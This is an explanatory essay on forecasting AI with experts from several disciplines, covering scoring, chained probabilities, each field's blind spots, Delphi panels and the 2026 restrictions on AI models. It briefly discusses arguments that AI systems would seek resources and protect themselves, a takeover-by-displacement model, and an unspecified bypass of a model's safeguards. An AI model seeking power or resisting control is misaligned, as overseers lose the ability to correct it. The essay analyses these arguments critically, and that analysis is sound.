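# Forecasting AI with Experts from Several Disciplines

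## What a forecast that draws on several disciplines has to combine

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) with experts from several disciplines means asking engineers, economists, lawyers, historians and others to work on the same questions about what AI systems will be able to do, who will use them, and what will change as a result. Organisers use written questionnaires, forecasting tournaments, workshops and shared computer models. Governments, companies and research funders want the answers because they must decide now on laws, training and investment whose value depends on how AI develops. Organisers consult several disciplines because no single field covers the subject. An engineer can judge whether a system will soon be able to do a task, but has no special knowledge of whether hospitals will buy it or courts will allow it.

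### Forecasts, scenarios and scores

A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or a range attached, such as "There is a 30% chance that US law firms will employ fewer people at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026." "AI will transform the legal profession" is not a forecast because it has neither. The probability expresses how strongly the forecaster expects the event, from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen). A single probability is hard to check, but a long run of them is easier. About three in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 30% should happen, for example. A forecaster who passes this check is called well calibrated.

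A scenario describes a possible future and need not have a probability attached. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope and tells civil servants to test a policy by asking how it would fare in all five. It expects the real future to mix elements of all of them, so nobody will be able to mark "Slow Burn" right or wrong in 2030.

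Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding later whether the event happened. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, describes a test it attributes to Phil Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters. A question passes this "clairvoyance test" if someone who could truly see the future could answer it with a definite yes or no. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because a clairvoyant would still have to ask what counts as decline. The guidelines suggest breaking it into questions that pass, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies before 2050. They also list a question about whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not give it, which fails for the same reason.

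The Brier score is the usual way to score a forecast once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all the questions. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives a useful baseline of 0.25, the score of anyone who answers 50% to every question.

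Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to announce what she believes. Suppose she privately believes that the chance of an event is *p* but announces *f*. Her expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and she makes the first term zero by announcing her true belief. If she believes 60% and announces 100% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

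Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to give the US Weather Bureau a score that would not tempt forecasters to forecast something other than what they expected, as older marking systems did. The score is based on the squared error of each probability, so lower is better. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who ruled out rain every time would score 0.30, and one who gave the base rate (how often it rained) of 30% every time would score 0.21. The actual forecaster scored about 0.10. Brier's own figures are twice as large because he added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which one each study used.

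Brier's colleagues forecast rain over six-hour periods and quickly learned how they had done. Forecasters of AI wait much longer, and they have no results at all on the largest question, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, makes this point and defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

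Some AI questions do resolve, though, and sooner than many experts expected. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. If the question resolves as yes, the experts at 81% will score 0.04 and those at 30% will score 0.49. The outcome may depend on what share of the work the resolution criteria require AI to have done.

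### The chain from capability to consequence

A forecast about AI in society combines several claims. The first is about capability, or what a system can do when tested. The second is about adoption, or how widely and quickly people and firms use that capability. The third is about law, which may forbid the use or require a human to approve it. The effects on jobs, prices, safety or anything else depend on all three. People who say they disagree about "AI" are often talking about different parts of the forecast.

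Sarma and colleagues trace a good deal of confusion in AI forecasting to experts predicting different events. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it becomes part of widely used products and when it begins to change society measurably. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, and economists typically forecast its effect on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

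How long the gaps last is disputed. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms first adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot requires much less change than reorganising a factory, so the two cases do little to settle the question. Even within a single office, capable tools may not speed up work. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems, experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster.

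The Government Office for Science ran into a similar problem when it revised its scenarios. Its earlier set, from 2023, had treated job losses as part of adoption. After peer reviewers commented, the office made job losses a separate uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. A country could adopt AI everywhere and keep its employment if the systems mostly help workers.

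An invented example shows what the chain does to the numbers. Take the question of whether, by the end of 2028, law firms will be using an AI system to run ordinary debt claims from the first letter to the last court filing, with no lawyer checking the work. An engineer gives 70% that a system will be able to do this as reliably as a competent lawyer. An economist gives 50% that firms would then use it. A lawyer gives 60% that the law would then allow it. For the event to happen all three things must hold, so the probabilities multiply:

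0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.21

The joint forecast is 21%, which none of the three experts stated or could have reached alone. The median and average of their answers are both 60%, but neither is meaningful here because the experts answered three different questions. If a fourth expert added a one-in-three chance that fees for such claims would then halve, the probability of the whole chain would fall to 7%.

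The word "then" in the economist's and the lawyer's answers means that each forecast must assume the earlier links have held. Suppose the economist misheard, and her 50% was the overall chance that the system will both work and find buyers. Multiplying by the engineer's 70% would count the doubt about the technology twice, and the right answer would be 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. The product is also sensitive to uncertainty in the individual estimates. The true joint figure is 12% if all three experts are ten points too high, and about 34% if all three are ten points too low.

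### Side by side, or joined

The three experts in the example could have submitted their numbers without working together any further. *Cross-Disciplinary Research on Learning and Instruction* uses "multidisciplinary" for this kind of work, in which each field handles its own aspect of a problem independently. It uses "interdisciplinary" for work that restructures and integrates the fields' approaches, though it notes that researchers have not agreed on the terms. *Interdisciplinary optimism?*, a study of Twitter posts about such research, makes much the same distinction. For forecasting, the practical difference is whether anybody works out how one expert's answer depends on another's.

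Suppose the lawyer thinks that lawmakers would relax the rules with 80% probability if firms pressed for it, and with 40% probability if they did not. If an organiser asks her alone, and she has no idea how keen firms will be, she treats their interest as 50% likely and reports 60%. But the joint forecast needs her estimate for the case in which firms do want the system, which is 80%. Using that figure raises the joint forecast from 21% to 28%, although nobody's beliefs have changed. The difference arises because the questionnaire had no question about how changes in the law depend on commercial interest.

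Surveys are poor at catching such connections. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) writes that surveys show what people think but not why, and recommends treating the results as evidence about current beliefs. This limit applies whether the respondents come from many fields or are all AI researchers, as in the best-known surveys. To get more than what Avin calls "an aggregate of single points-of-view", organisers need to have the experts interact.

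A single combined probability, such as 21%, does not show whether the doubt lies with the technology, the market or the law. A government that wanted the system in use would fund research to address a technical doubt but amend a statute to address a legal one. It seems sensible to publish the separate probabilities alongside their product, so that a reader who trusts the engineer's estimate but doubts the lawyer's can recalculate the forecast.

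### The case for mixing fields, and the worry about noise

Avin thinks more highly of specialists' arguments than of their predictions. He finds that economists, philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have all written careful books about AI's future, but that the predictions in them "tend to fare poorly". He lists partial perspectives and hidden feedback mechanisms among the causes. An economist with a partial perspective might take today's systems as fixed, and an engineer with one might assume that anything useful gets used.

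Hidden feedback is subtler, and Moore's Law is a good example. Gordon Moore observed that the power of computer chips was rising regularly, and his forecast that it would keep doing so held for decades. The chip industry had built its plans around the forecast, and Moore himself came to describe it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every firm knew that if it missed the predicted pace, it would fall behind its competitors. An engineer studying only transistors would have missed part of the reason the forecast held. Sarma and colleagues, who give this example, expect AI forecasts to influence events in a similar way, by attracting money and talent or alarming regulators.

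They also write in their review that AGI forecasting "draws heavily on a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives". Computer scientists dominate the field, and the reviewers think they are badly placed to predict how a technology spreads through an economy. The reviewers recommend bringing in econometricians (economists who specialise in statistical measurement), cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, to expose blind spots and challenge assumptions that current forecasters share.

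The evidence that specialists predict AI badly is fairly good. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose work Avin cites, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. That finding does not show whether narrow training was the cause, or whether a mixture of specialists would have done better. The recommendation from Sarma and colleagues is a judgement about where blind spots probably lie. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. This counts against their recommendation, because it means that at least some of the disagreement does not come from people's disciplines.

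But outsiders may add noise. A historian who last read about AI two years ago may hold views on its abilities that were already wrong at the time. Avin concedes that too broad a group can become unmanageable and that gaps in knowledge can derail a discussion.

The strongest data for the worry come from Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of scores on standard AI tests between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people in any field with a measured record of very accurate forecasts on short-range questions) both expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were furthest off. A year later the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Errors in the same direction are worse than random errors, which tend to cancel when an organiser averages many people's answers.

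Steinhardt's questions all concerned capability, though, and his superforecasters were generalists, not lawyers answering questions about law. The invented legal example suggests that this difference matters. Suppose the correct probability that the law would allow the system is 60%. If the organisers leave the lawyer out and nobody considers the law, they in effect set that probability at 100%, and the joint forecast is 35%, 14 points too high. If they include a lawyer who misjudges her own field and says 40%, the forecast is 14%, seven points too low. The panel would be better off without her only if she said less than 20%.

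Suppose the same lawyer also forecasts capability and guesses 30%. If the organisers average that with the engineer's 70%, the joint forecast drops from 21% to 15% because of an opinion she had no particular grounds for. Noise is therefore a much greater worry when a panel pools everyone's answers to every question than when each expert supplies an estimate that would otherwise be missing.

In practice, it is often unclear who on a panel is the expert. An AI researcher may never have practised forecasting, and a superforecaster may know little about AI systems. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each of them on the question of AGI.

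## What each discipline knows, and where its habits mislead

Without general weights for experts, an organiser has to decide whom to trust on each question. It helps to know what evidence each field relies on and what its members tend to do when a question falls outside their field.

### Engineers and computer scientists

Engineers forecast AI mainly by extending trends. They plot results on a standard test against time, fit a curve, and read off a future date or score. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, supports this method. It notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-term progress has been surprisingly regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and that AI's results in game playing and computer vision have followed similar trends. It also cites a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts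 did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. If the same holds for AI, engineers' trend lines may be more accurate than their opinions.

A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose a curve. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects meant to represent paid remote work across the economy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed 16.1% eight months later. If she uses only those two scores to forecast another eight months ahead, to February 2027, a straight line gives about 30%. An exponential curve gives 104%, which is impossible. A logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears 100%, gives 59%. All three curves pass through both points, so she has to choose between them on other grounds.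 The forecast also depends on when she makes it. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as the next-best model, so the same exercise a few weeks earlier would have produced a much flatter trend.

Even an accurate trend covers only what the test measures. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern machine learning, said people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Software became good at reading scans, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Reading images takes up only part of a radiologist's day, and hospitals also want a person who is responsible for the diagnosis.

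Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces errors like this to fallacies common among AI researchers, including the belief that success on a narrow task is a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. She notes that the field has swung between optimism and disappointment since the 1950s, and that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions proved much harder to build than people expected. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after her paper, and conversational companions no longer belong on that list. Forecasters who extrapolate from past disappointments can be just as wrong as those who extrapolate from test scores.

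### Economists

An economist looking at the radiologists would ask what limits the output of the whole hospital. Suppose reading scans fills 40% of the working day and software does all of it instantly. Staff still have to do the other 60%, so they can see at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as many patients. Making the software ten times better at reading scans would not raise that limit. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its original level, so automating even 90% of a job allows at most a tenfold increase. Economists call the remaining work a bottleneck, and looking for it is probably the most useful thing they bring to an AI forecast.

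Forecasters with other backgrounds reason this way too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a round that asked how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many panellists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. Others replied that AI might reduce poverty, and so reduce deaths where they are highest. Both groups accept that there is a bottleneck but disagree about whether AI can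 widen it. The bottleneck formula leaves this question out because it treats the remaining work as fixed.

Economists also start from base rates, and the panel's forecasts of happiness show how strongly a steady record can anchor predictions. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their lives 5.44 on average in 2025, a figure that had barely moved in over a decade. No group's median forecast for any year up to 2040 went above 6.1, even in the scenario where AI progresses rapidly. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had shifted the average much. This is good evidence about financial crises and pandemics, but the rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and no year in the record resembles that. A base rate becomes less reliable as the imagined future moves away from the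 cases behind it, and forecasters can't tell from the base rate alone when that has happened.

The same caution applies to adoption lags, such as the slow payoff from electricity in factories.

### Historians

Choosing which past technology to compare AI with is a job for historians. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, use atomic weapons to argue that a technology's effects depend on when and where it appears. They first recount the bomb's history. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and, worried about its military use, offered the patent to the British War Office, which turned it down. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Szilard and others helped draft Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about German research. The United States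 tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month, and the Cold War arms race followed.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen then imagine the physics being discovered by the early 1930s. Several countries might have built the bomb during the Great Depression, while Germany was rearming under Hitler and Japan was expanding in Asia. Virmajoki and Laakkonen do not claim to know what would have followed. Governments might have used the weapons early in regional wars, or fear of them might have prevented the Second World War. The bomb would have worked the same way in either decade, so someone who studied only the physics could not have predicted which of these histories would follow. Szilard foresaw the weapon before almost anyone else, but he had no comparable way to foresee the Cold War.

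For AI they recommend writing two sets of scenarios, one for the technology and one for the society around it, and then "injecting" each AI scenario into each social one. Their example is software that groups research papers by topic and suggests links between distant fields. It could start new collaborations in a future where universities have begun to remove the barriers between departments, but would achieve little in one where those barriers remain.

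They accept that nobody can have direct evidence about a history that did not happen, but answer that choosing cases carefully can keep the speculation under control. I think it would be a bigger problem to treat the date and the setting as independent, and the atomic case shows why they are not. The United States paid for the bomb because it was at war. If physicists had discovered fission in a poor and peaceful 1932, no government might have spent the money for years. Rivalry between countries probably speeds up AI research too, so fast AI progress and high international tension are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent.

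A historian who compares AI only to the atomic bomb, or only to the electrification of factories, has also in effect given a forecast before making any argument. Fission went from discovery to use in under seven years because one government wanted one product at almost any price. The economic benefits of electricity came slowly because thousands of factory owners each had to rebuild a workplace. AI has both kinds of customer. On the government side, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the US National Security Agency uses Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software, in operations against adversaries.

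### Ecologists

Ecologists have a method for finding questions that few people are asking yet. The conservation biologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run an annual "horizon scan" since 2009 to find little-known developments that could matter for wildlife. About two dozen participants consult their own networks and each submit a few issues. Everyone then privately scores the issues for novelty and likely importance, and the organisers drop those with lower scores. Each remaining issue goes to participants who did not propose it, and they look for reasons to think it is unimportant or already well known. The group then meets to discuss each issue, scores the list again in private, and publishes the fifteen highest-scoring issues. The procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers between them.

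The resulting list carries no probabilities, but people can check it later. Ten years after the first scan, Sutherland and colleagues found that five of its fifteen topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a small effect, and three had not emerged. That looks like a respectable record, but a fair test would also count developments that changed conservation but were not on the list. For an AI panel, the method is most useful before forecasting starts, when organisers are choosing questions.

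Ecology also offers a comparison between AI and an invasive species that displaces the residents. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies compete, so the systems that spread may be those best at gaining resources and influence, regardless of what their makers want.

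Ecologists have a standard model of displacement, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which can test how far the comparison holds. Call the number of residents *H* and the number of newcomers *A*:

d*H*/d*t* = *r* *H* (1 − (*H* + *aA*)/*K*)

d*A*/d*t* = *s* *A* (1 − (*A* + *bH*)/*L*)

*r* and *s* are the growth rates of the residents and the newcomers, and *K* and *L* are the numbers each population could sustain alone. The coefficient *a* measures how much each newcomer takes from the residents' supply, and *b* measures how much each resident takes from the newcomers' supply. A few newcomers can spread among established residents if *L* is greater than *bK*. They eliminate the residents if *K* is also less than *aL*. With *K* and *L* both at 100, *b* at 0.5 and *a* at 1.2, the residents die out. If *a* is only 0.6, because the newcomers mostly live on something else, the populations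 settle at about 57 residents and 71 newcomers.

Part of the model applies to AI. People and AI systems draw on the same limited supplies of electricity, land and paid work, and the less their needs overlap, the better the prospects for living side by side. But *L* is the number of AI systems that could keep going with no people at all, and it is close to zero at present because people run the power stations and the chip factories. With *L* near zero, *K* cannot be less than *aL*, so the newcomers cannot eliminate the residents. AI systems today are more like wheat or chickens, whose numbers grew because people wanted them. Comparing them to an invader would make sense if machines could maintain their own power supply and factories, and when that might happen is a question for engineers. The equations also track only population sizes, so they cannot represent people losing control over important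 decisions without a fall in their numbers.

### Philosophers

Philosophers analyze concepts, which helps when two forecasters use the same word to mean different things. They also make arguments with many steps about questions on which there is little data. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of each step tend to distrust such arguments, but some of the most influential claims about AI have taken this form.

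Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five of the best-known AI predictions, two of them by philosophers. They classified what each one claimed as a date or outcome, a scenario, a plan, or a general point about the difficulties facing AI. They also classified its support, which might be a causal model, an extrapolated pattern, a comparison with similar cases (the "outside view"), a philosophical argument, or somebody's judgement. They then identified each prediction's testable claims, made its hidden assumptions explicit, and compared it with the evidence.

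Hubert Dreyfus did best among the philosophers. His 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* attacked the claims of the field's founders. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts that he saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving, and argued that machines lacked abilities people use all the time, such as taking account of context. *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of a chapter on him by Armstrong and others, attributes the prediction to the outside view, philosophical argument and the judgement of a non-expert. It concludes that Dreyfus, an outsider, understood the field's prospects better than its own researchers.

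Dreyfus was right about the next couple of decades. But his doubts also applied to early neural networks, whose descendants now translate and recognise images very well. He had noticed a real slowdown, but his explanation, that there was something digital computers could not do, held up much less well than the observation.

John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 is harder to mark as a prediction. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for matching Chinese symbols. The man's answers make sense to people outside, though he understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Because he allowed that the answers might be perfect, the argument implies almost nothing about what AI systems will be able to do, and Armstrong and colleagues found little in it to test. It may still help a panel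 see that someone who says AI will never "really" understand law may agree completely with a colleague's forecast that it will win cases.

The three other predictions came from AI researchers and an inventor. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, predicted that ten scientists could make significant progress in one summer. Its organisers knew as much about the subject as anyone alive, but they were far too confident. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many dated predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Volunteers rated 42% of a sample as true or weakly true, which is not bad for such specific claims but well below Kurzweil's own estimate of his record. The fifth was Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. Armstrong and colleagues valued it as a warning to designers, but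 were more doubtful about it as a prediction about every such system.

They generally advise forecasters to trust explicit models over expert judgement alone, state their assumptions, make predictions that can be proved wrong, and be less certain about all of them. They have a low opinion of experts' dates because more than a third of forecasters in the collection of 95 predictions mentioned earlier put human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time of writing.

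Five cases are weak evidence, and choosing famous ones may have skewed the sample. When Armstrong announced the paper online, a reader objected that Dreyfus was on the list because he had turned out to be partly right, and that picking well-known predictions would turn up mistaken experts and perceptive outsiders. The objection seems correct to me about the favorable assessment of Dreyfus, since nobody has written case studies of the forgotten critics from 1965, but it does not affect the finding about dates.

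### Legal scholars

Legal scholars know which rules exist, who can enforce them and who pays when something goes wrong. Liability alone can determine whether a firm adopts a system. In the earlier example of the automated debt claim, a firm might refuse to use a reliable, legal system because its insurer would not cover the system's mistakes.

The summer of 2026 provided an unusually close test of forecasts about law. In its ninth round (19 May to 10 June), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also said 50% by 2030.

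| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public; Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's safeguards, goes only to selected organisations |
| 10 June | The panel's ninth round closes |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
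| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to two models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

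The institute decided that this did not count, because the directive came after the models' release and the question was about restricting a release. The wording clearly supports that ruling for Fable 5, but less clearly for Mythos 5, which had never been available to the public. GPT-5.6 comes closer to meeting the criteria. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The timing fits, but it is not obvious whether a government "restricts" a release when a company agrees to its request to hold back. The institute said it would watch whether the events around GPT-5.6 met its criteria.

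So the forecast remained open, but we can still estimate how surprised the panel should have been. An expert who spread her 25% evenly over the period up to 2028 gave about a 1% chance to the event happening in the three weeks after the survey closed. In those weeks, the government took one action that missed the criteria by three days and another that arguably met them. If the GPT-5.6 request counted, her 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.56.

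The institute's summary of the panellists' reasons does not include export controls. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision in the spring to withhold an earlier version of Mythos from the public, and to powers that European regulators would gain in August. Those who expected a late one said that companies' voluntary restraint made state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its release. The 12 June directive fit that last description rather well, though the group had offered that point as a reason to expect delay.

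Some lawyers were already discussing export controls before the directive. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal essay published four days earlier, described export controls and wide executive discretion as favoured tools of the administration. But it discussed export controls mainly as a contrast with the new, voluntary order, and said that the courts would quickly block any compulsory licensing of AI models that had no basis in statute. Another essay on the same site, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), said the order's text "slams the door" on compulsory review. That was a fair reading of the order, but it was a poor guide to what happened over the next two weeks.

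The government did find a statute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis from three days after the directive, explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company at once by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible for controlling the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let others run a copy, but was much less sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that a bill to change this was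 still before Congress.

A lawyer who reasoned from those opinions could reasonably have concluded that the government had no power to do what it did on 12 June. But Anthropic obeyed within hours. One of its customers sued, and the restrictions ended in less than three weeks. Lawyers habitually ask whether a rule would survive in court, but a forecaster also has to ask whether the people affected will comply before a court decides. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that AI companies had probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

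One analyst says that events have proved him correct. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, he recalls arguing at the signing that the supposedly voluntary order set up compulsory licensing. He does seem to have been right, but a single success that the forecaster himself selects is weak evidence of skill. By October the government had still not published its testing framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so even a specialist had no text from which to forecast the next decision.

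### Industry staff

People who work at AI companies see test results months before anyone else, and they know which models are in training and which releases have been delayed. In the Mythos affair, the important facts were how strong the safeguards were and what a tester had got past them, and both were known only inside companies. But employees' salaries, shares and reputations depend on what others believe about AI.

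Financial interest can push forecasts towards exaggeration, though it does not always. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an early report on the panel, found that its experts expected considerably slower and smaller changes than the leaders of the main AI companies had predicted. Company leaders gain when investors expect great things, but that does not make them wrong, especially since Steinhardt's figures showed that outside forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on AI tests.

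Companies have the opposite incentive when they describe the dangers of their own products. Anthropic said that the method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic knew the model best but also had the most to lose. The warning about the method reportedly came from Amazon, which, as Rozenshtein notes, is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Amazon was therefore reporting a fault in a product it earns money from, and a warning like that deserves more weight than a self-interested reassurance.

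A forecaster can calculate how much to discount a statement because its source has an interest in the matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a company's next model will pass a demanding test, and an employee then says it will. If employees say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the statement is 1.5 times as likely when it is true. The forecaster's odds rise from 2:3 to 1:1, or a probability of 50%. If an independent tester says it instead, and testers say it 90% of the time when it is true and only 15% of the time when it is false, the odds rise to 4:1, or 80%. The employee may know more than the tester, but her statement moves the forecast less because she would often have made it even if it were false.

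An organiser can get more out of her by asking questions whose answers her interest affects least, such as "What did the model score last week, and on which test?" rather than "How soon will it transform medicine?" The main obstacle is then confidentiality, because her employer often forbids her to give the most useful answers.

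## The panel: who is asked, and how the rounds work

A professor, a civil servant and an employee of an AI company may each know something the other two need, but they are unlikely to say it freely in front of one another. The civil servant has to defend a government's position, and the employee has signed a confidentiality agreement. A junior researcher may not want to contradict the person who will review her next paper. Organisers therefore often keep the experts apart and have them argue in writing.

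### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends every participant the same questions and asks for estimates with reasons. She removes the names and summarises the answers, typically as the median and the range that covers the middle half of the group. She then sends everyone the summary and the reasons, and each participant can revise their estimates. When the answers stop changing much, or after a fixed number of rounds, she publishes the final median and spread, without requiring the participants to agree.

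The Delphi method comes from RAND, which in the 1950s worked mainly for the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published its first experiment in 1963, about ten years after running it. They asked seven experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. This first panel already drew on several disciplines, with four economists, a specialist in how buildings withstand bombing, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000. After five questionnaires the range was far narrower, but nobody has been able to check the answer, and people who read the same summary can converge on a wrong number as easily as on a right one. In 1964 RAND used the method to forecast science, automation and space travel decades ahead.

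*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for studying AI with anonymous rounds and feedback. Anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity, and feedback removes disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently. Both problems are worse on a mixed panel than on a panel from one field, because members of a mixed panel judge one another's standing by unfamiliar standards and use the same words to mean different things. Anonymity also lets people change their minds without embarrassment, which matters most to those whose employers have taken a public position.

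Sharing written reasons between rounds can help panellists see how their forecasts are connected, which a one-off survey cannot do. In the earlier example of the automated debt claim, the economist would read in the second round that the lawyer's 60% depended on how keen firms were. The organiser could then ask the lawyer for the figure that the joint forecast needs. The economist would miss this connection if the organiser circulated only the numbers.

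Anonymity can also hide expertise. If a summary removes people's fields along with their names, readers can't tell a lawyer's remark about export rules from an engineer's guess about them. Organisers can label each remark by field, but if the panel has only one lawyer, the label identifies that person.

### Two Delphi studies of AI

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) ran an early Delphi study on how to forecast AI, *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 32 experts from universities, government, industry and non-profit organisations, most of whom had worked in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered four open questions, including which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. The facilitators merged the answers into lists and sent them back for comment. Twelve participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

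Participants rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a mean score of 4.62, followed by how to make forecasts useful to decision makers, at 4.54. They rated the question of how effective long-term AI forecasting can be at 4.10 for importance but 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score on the list. Among methods, they most favoured combinations of statistics and human judgement (4.52). They gave the Delphi method 3.69, forecasting tournaments 2.99 and calibration training 2.79.

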